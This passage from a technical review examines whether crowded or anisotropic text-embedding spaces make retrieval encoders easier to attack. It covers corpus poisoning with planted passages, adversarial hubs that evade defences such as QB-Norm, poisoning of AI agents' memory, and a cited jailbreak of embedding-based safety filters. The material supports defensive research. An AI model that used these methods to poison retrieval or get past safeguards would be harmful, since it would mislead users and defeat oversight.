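The scoring rule doesn't fully explain why some encoders are easier to exploit either. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025) compared older encoders that use dot products. An attack with ten planted passages reached the top 20 for about 97% of queries on Contriever, but for only 1% to 4% on DPR.

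The trend may extend beyond document search, as *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) links successful attacks on the long-term memory of AI agents to the same unevenness. Newer encoders are not clearly safer, since Ben-Tov and Sharif found Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B about as vulnerable to attacks on one concept as the average of their nine encoders. To find out whether crowding is the cause, researchers need a larger set of encoders, such as the one Li and colleagues tested in 2026, or an experiment that changes how evenly one encoder spreads its embeddings.

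### Hubs made on purpose

A planted passage that many queries retrieve is a hub, which is why Habler and colleagues treat hubs as a security weakness. They cite an extreme case from *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024), in which one planted image, made using only 100 captions, ranked first for over 21,000 of 25,000 test captions.

Methods for reducing natural hubs can miss planted ones. QB-Norm, for example, uses a set of sample queries to find items that appear in too many results, and lowers their scores. But it misses a newly planted hub until the system updates its list of hubs, and according to the 2024 paper, constant updating is impractical for real systems. Habler and colleagues add that an attacker can aim a hub at a single topic, so that it rarely appears in other searches and doesn't stand out in the overall counts.

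Pathak (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Redundancy*, compared QB-Norm and a similar method, NNN, with a simple count test that removes a document if at least 14 sample queries retrieve it. Pathak planted a hub in a new topic, COVID research, for which the system had few sample queries, and let all three methods add samples as new queries arrived. The count test removed the hub after it had appeared in the results of 17 queries. The hub appeared for 42 queries with QB-Norm and 43 with NNN, and neither method ever excluded it. Pathak attributes this to both methods lowering the scores of the hub and its neighbours together, which leaves the hub's rank almost unchanged.

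Crowding may help this kind of defence. When Pathak repeated the test with E5, the existing sample queries were enough to catch the hub from the start in all four topics tried. E5 places queries on a new topic only about 18° from the centre of the existing queries, compared with 36° for BGE, so a hub near the new topic is also near many existing queries. The participation ratios of the two sets of queries were similar (87 and 96), which suggests that the difference comes from angular uniformity rather than variance uniformity.

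Pathak and Sharma (2026) make a related argument in *When Global Gating Is Enough*. Before letting a document into the collection, they count how many sample queries would retrieve it. They argue that in a crowded encoder, a document close to one topic's queries is also fairly close to every other topic's, so one threshold should work for all topics. In their tests, setting a separate threshold for each topic brought no benefit on any of five encoders.

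But the comparison across encoders gives this explanation little support. A single threshold caught every effective topic-specific hub on MiniLM, the least crowded of the five encoders, but only 58% on e5-large, the most crowded. The test also can't distinguish an attack from a naturally popular document. On BGE, it flagged 86% of natural hubs but only about 1% of ordinary documents. Someone would still have to check where the flagged documents came from.

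### Removing the offset after training

If the offset is the problem, a system can remove it without retraining the encoder. In the simple model, removing the shared component from every embedding and rescaling to length 1 lowers the planted vector's best score with 100 unrelated queries from 0.894 to 0.1. The relevant passage keeps a score of 0.5.

Some evidence for this defence comes from text filters that use embeddings to detect harmful requests and answers. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models*, found that subtracting the mean embedding and rescaling largely restored these filters' accuracy under attack and also improved their accuracy on ordinary text.

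Removing the offset also seems to reduce accuracy little or not at all. Ren and colleagues removed the mean direction from five encoders and compared scores on several hundred tasks per encoder. The average score rose by 0.62 points for e5-large-instruct and 0.69 for Snowflake-m, and fell by 0.05 for MiniLM, which has little offset to remove. Full whitening lowered the score of all five, by 0.6 to 5.2 points, with the largest loss on e5-large-instruct. Designers who want to remove the attacker's initial advantage should therefore remove the offset and leave the other directions unchanged.

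Nobody seems to have tested this correction against planted passages in a search system. An attacker who knows about it could design passages for the corrected embeddings. The correction also can't remove the similarity between queries about the same topic, because search depends on that similarity. Although MiniLM and aMPNet have almost no offset, ten planted passages still reached the top ten for 38% and 27% of queries about a concept.

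## A direct test: spreading a text encoder's embeddings and measuring robustness

In April 2026, Li and colleagues published a comparison of newer text encoders and an experiment that changed how crowded one encoder's embeddings were. In the comparison, encoders with more crowded embeddings lost more accuracy on misspelled queries and, on one dataset, were easier to poison. But training an encoder to make its embeddings far less crowded didn't consistently improve how it handled altered queries.

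### Seven encoders and 36 correlations

The comparison covers one BERT-style encoder, BGE-M3, and six encoders built on large language models: Qwen3-Embedding-8B, Linq, GTE (the gte-Qwen2 of earlier sections), ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed. The last three specialise in queries that require reasoning. Li and colleagues left Contriever out of the correlations because it ranks by dot product, which is a separate weakness.

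They embedded documents from three collections: MS MARCO, NQ (questions answered from Wikipedia) and HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles). For each encoder and collection they measured average cosine on 100,000 random pairs of documents and IsoScore on 100,000 documents. Then they altered the test queries in five ways:

- **Misspelling:** one keyword gets a typing error, such as "paryt" for "party".
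- **Reordering:** two words swap places.
- **Synonyms:** a program replaces one word with a near-synonym, sometimes clumsily ("arriving out" for "come out").
- **Paraphrase:** a language model rewrites the query, or a program translates it into another language and back.
- **Keywords:** only the content words remain, as in "donkey talk bible".

The damage is the percentage by which nDCG@10 falls. Success of corpus poisoning is a sixth measure of robustness, so two measures of evenness and three collections give 36 correlations. These are the ones with average cosine that Li and colleagues single out:

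| Change or attack | NQ | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Reordering | – | 0.92 | – |
| Synonyms | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Paraphrase | – | – | 0.79 |
| Corpus poisoning | – | 0.91 | – |

Seven of the nine are statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the 0.75 and 0.71 on HotpotQA just miss it. Chance alone would make about two of 36 correlations significant, so at least some of these are probably real. But with only seven encoders, the estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.91 runs from about 0.50 to 0.99. A strict correction for 36 tests would require a correlation of about 0.94, and only the 0.97 for synonyms on MS MARCO reaches that.

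The three collections also aren't three independent tests, because the same seven encoders appear in each. On MS MARCO, misspelling lowered the scores of DIVER and ReasonEmbed by about 27% and of BGE-M3 by about 17%, compared with 6% to 12% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, Linq and GTE. DIVER, ReasonEmbed and BGE-M3 were also the only three of the seven against which planted passages succeeded more than 1% of the time on that collection. The high correlations on MS MARCO may therefore largely reflect one difference between two groups of encoders, counted several times.

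For the five query changes, IsoScore's correlations were weak and differed in sign. For corpus poisoning, they were 0.65 on NQ, 0.62 on HotpotQA and 0.14 on MS MARCO. These would suggest that encoders that used more of their dimensions were easier to poison, but none was statistically significant.

Li and colleagues also tried the average spectral norm of the encoders' weight matrices. A matrix's spectral norm is the most it can stretch any vector, and an encoder that stretches its inputs less might react less to small changes. But none of the correlations between this average and robustness was significant either. Size predicted robustness better within the Qwen3 family. Going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters reduced the damage from misspelling on NQ from 17.4% to 10.1%, and poisoning success on HotpotQA from 25.1% to 11.0%. But ReasonEmbed also has 8 billion parameters and was much more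 fragile than Qwen3-Embedding-8B, so size can't explain the differences between families.

### Poisoning success varies by collection

With 50 planted passages and full access to the encoder's weights, the attack reached the top 20 results for these shares of test queries:

| Encoder | NQ | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
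| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Linq was nearly immune to poisoning on MS MARCO but was the second easiest of the seven encoders to poison on HotpotQA. No single property of an encoder, such as its average cosine, can explain this reversal unless the property also changes a lot between collections. So the correlation of 0.91 on MS MARCO only weakly supports Ben-Tov and Sharif's proposal that isotropy deters poisoning.

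Wang and colleagues' attacks on AI agents' memory provide somewhat better support. Arctic was among the crowded encoders in their data, so it may not be the exception it seemed to be in Ben-Tov and Sharif's figures.

Li and colleagues also tested attackers who lacked the target encoder's weights, and these attacks rarely worked. Passages built against one encoder fooled another less than 1% of the time for every pair, even when the target was Contriever. Li and colleagues didn't test attackers who first train an imitation of the target, an approach that could work much better.

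### A penalty that removed most of the crowding

To find out whether crowding causes fragility, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on MS MARCO with an added penalty on the cosine similarity between documents. They trained only an adapter, with a method called LoRA. They report the effect on FiQA, a collection of about 58,000 forum posts on finance with 648 test questions:

| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
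|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | 0.801 | 0.139 |
| nDCG@10 | 35.5 | 35.5 |

The penalty spread the embeddings as intended without reducing accuracy, but the new encoder was not consistently more robust across the five kinds of query change. Li and colleagues conclude that average cosine is useful for spotting fragile encoders but is not, by itself, a good training target.

This experiment is the most direct evidence so far, because it changes how crowded one encoder's embeddings are instead of comparing encoders that differ in many ways. But it covers only one small model and one penalty. Li and colleagues give no separate figures for the five query changes, so "no consistent" could still include a modest improvement on one of them. The encoder was also fairly weak. BGE-M3 scores 41.1 on FiQA, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B scores 64.7.

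### Why the same weaknesses could remain

Li and colleagues don't explain the result, but the geometry suggests a simple reason. What follows is an inference from their figures.

Average cosine is the squared length of the mean embedding, so the fall from 0.801 to 0.139 corresponds to a drop in that length from 0.895 to 0.373. The penalty removed most of the offset the embeddings shared. Li and colleagues don't give an IsoScore for the new encoder, so we can't tell from the reported figures whether the penalty also changed how evenly the embeddings spread around that offset.

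The fixed-offset encoder from the first section ranks documents in the same order with or without its offset, because the offset adds the same amount to every document's score. This holds for any query, including a misspelled one, so if a misspelling pushes the right document down the list, removing the offset won't move it back up.

For example, suppose the query has the same offset as the documents, and the part of its embedding that depends on content has a cosine of 0.6 with the right document's and 0.4 with a wrong one's. A typing error lowers the 0.6 to 0.3. The scores are then:

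| Query and document | Average cosine 0.801 | Average cosine 0.139 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct spelling, right document | 0.920 | 0.656 |
| Correct spelling, wrong document | 0.881 | 0.483 |
| Misspelled, right document | 0.861 | 0.397 |
| Misspelled, wrong document | 0.881 | 0.483 |

The scores in the second column are much farther apart, but both encoders still rank the wrong document first for the misspelled query. Only a change in the cosine of 0.3 would help, and the penalty does not train the encoder to make that change because it compares documents with other documents, never a query with its misspelled version.

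This account predicts an unchanged nDCG@10, but the result doesn't prove it, because gains on some queries could have cancelled losses on others. Comparing the two encoders' top ten results for each query would be a better check.

Real offsets aren't constant, so the argument can only be approximate. Ren and colleagues found that the mean direction of one multilingual E5 encoder hardly depends on language. The mean over English sentences had a cosine of 0.973 with the mean over ten languages. Such a direction carries little information about content. But when they removed the mean direction from 38 encoders, search scores clearly improved for 22 and clearly fell for 4, so the rankings must have changed somewhat. Five encoders from the Snowflake family accounted for about 80% of the total effect on search.

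The argument also doesn't apply to directions in which documents differ. A few dominant directions like these can distort rankings, and a penalty that weakened them might change which queries fail, but a penalty on average cosine doesn't target them. Parupudi found that on encoders with such dominant directions, replacing cosine with measures based on ranks or absolute differences improved agreement with the benchmarks by about 20% on average. None of these replacements helped noticeably on evenly spread encoders.

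If this account is right, the correlation across encoders needs another explanation. Perhaps some kinds of training both leave a large offset and do little to make the encoder robust to typing errors. Li and colleagues suggest training directly for robustness, for example with a loss that gives a query and its paraphrase similar embeddings. RoCL does much the same for images and their attacked versions.

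### The attack missing from the experiment

Li and colleagues do not report corpus-poisoning results for the encoder trained with the penalty. This is a serious gap, because removing an offset is most likely to help against poisoning. The ranking argument covers only ordinary documents, and a planted passage's embedding can have a larger component along the shared direction than the embeddings of ordinary documents do.

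In the previous section's simple model, a planted vector along the shared direction would have a cosine of 0.895 with every query before the penalty. A relevant document that matches half of the query's content would have a slightly higher cosine, 0.901. After the penalty, the planted vector's cosine would fall to 0.373 and the document's to 0.570. If the rest of each embedding spreads over 130 dimensions, as in the earlier calculation, about 50 of FiQA's documents would outrank the planted vector by chance after the penalty, compared with none before it.

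So the penalty might well make it harder for one passage to appear in the results for many unrelated queries, even though it had no consistent effect on robustness to misspellings. It would probably help less against passages aimed at a single topic, because queries on one topic already resemble one another. Li and colleagues already had the encoder and the attack, so testing this would take fairly little work.

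### GTE, the encoder that the attack never fooled

GTE had an attack success rate of 0% on all three collections, with both 10 and 50 planted passages, in all five repetitions. It was also the most stable encoder overall under query changes. Li and colleagues couldn't explain why, and GTE's developers haven't published enough about its training to determine the reason.

Tsukagoshi and Sasano found that GTE leaves more than nine-tenths of its dimensions nearly unused, even when given instructions for search, so an even spread over them isn't the reason.

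Li and colleagues tested one possible cause. GTE can represent each word using the words both before and after it, while most encoders built on language models use only the words before it. They converted Qwen3-0.6B to use context from both directions and fine-tuned it on MS MARCO, but its robustness did not consistently improve. Earlier research suggests such a conversion needs far more training than they gave it, so they consider the explanation plausible but unconfirmed.

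The rate of exactly zero could also be partly due to a failure of the attack. HotFlip uses gradients to estimate which word swap will help the attack most. If those estimates are poor for GTE, the search could fail even though harmful passages exist. Testing GTE with a different kind of attack would help rule this out.

### Related experiments on isotropy and attacks

Nobody seems to have followed up by training a search encoder for isotropy and then attacking it with planted passages. The closest experiment is slightly older and concerns classifiers. In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with a built-in module called PuRe. For each text, PuRe removes the strongest direction from the word vectors, then combines the resulting vectors with a simple form of attention instead of a plain average.

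They attacked the classifiers with TextFooler, which swaps important words for synonyms until the answer changes. These are the results for BERT on SST2, a set of film reviews:

| Version | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.1% | 6.3% |
| Direction removed | 91.7% | 10.3% |
| New way of combining vectors | 92.0% | 16.1% |
| Both (PuRe) | 90.9% | 30.4% |

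The full module made BERT much more robust, and the paper attributes this to a more isotropic space. But removing the strongest direction, the step meant to increase isotropy, added only 4 points by itself. Randomness also seems to matter. PuRe finds the strongest direction with a fast randomized method. When an exact calculation replaced it, accuracy under attack fell from 30.4% to 24.5% on SST2 and from 17.2% to 3.9% on MRPC, a paraphrase task where ordinary fine-tuning gets 2.3%. The exact version removes the same kind of direction, so isotropy can't explain most of the gain on MRPC. Wang, Xiao and colleagues suspect that the randomness makes attacks harder to construct.

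The benefit was also smaller on Qwen2.5, a newer model. Removing one direction raised accuracy under attack from 5.7% to 9.1%, and removing three raised it to 13.2%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 93.5% to 91.2%.

For search systems, the only tests are of corrections made after training. In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who can insert vectors directly into a database, without writing texts that produce them. They added vectors equal to about 1% of the collection. These appeared in about 30% of top-ten results when placed near the centre of all the stored vectors, and in about 80% when placed near the centres of separate clusters. Methods for reducing hubs either lowered search accuracy a lot or gave little protection. A penalty that removes only the offset shared by all documents would still leave the cluster centres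 for an attacker to use.
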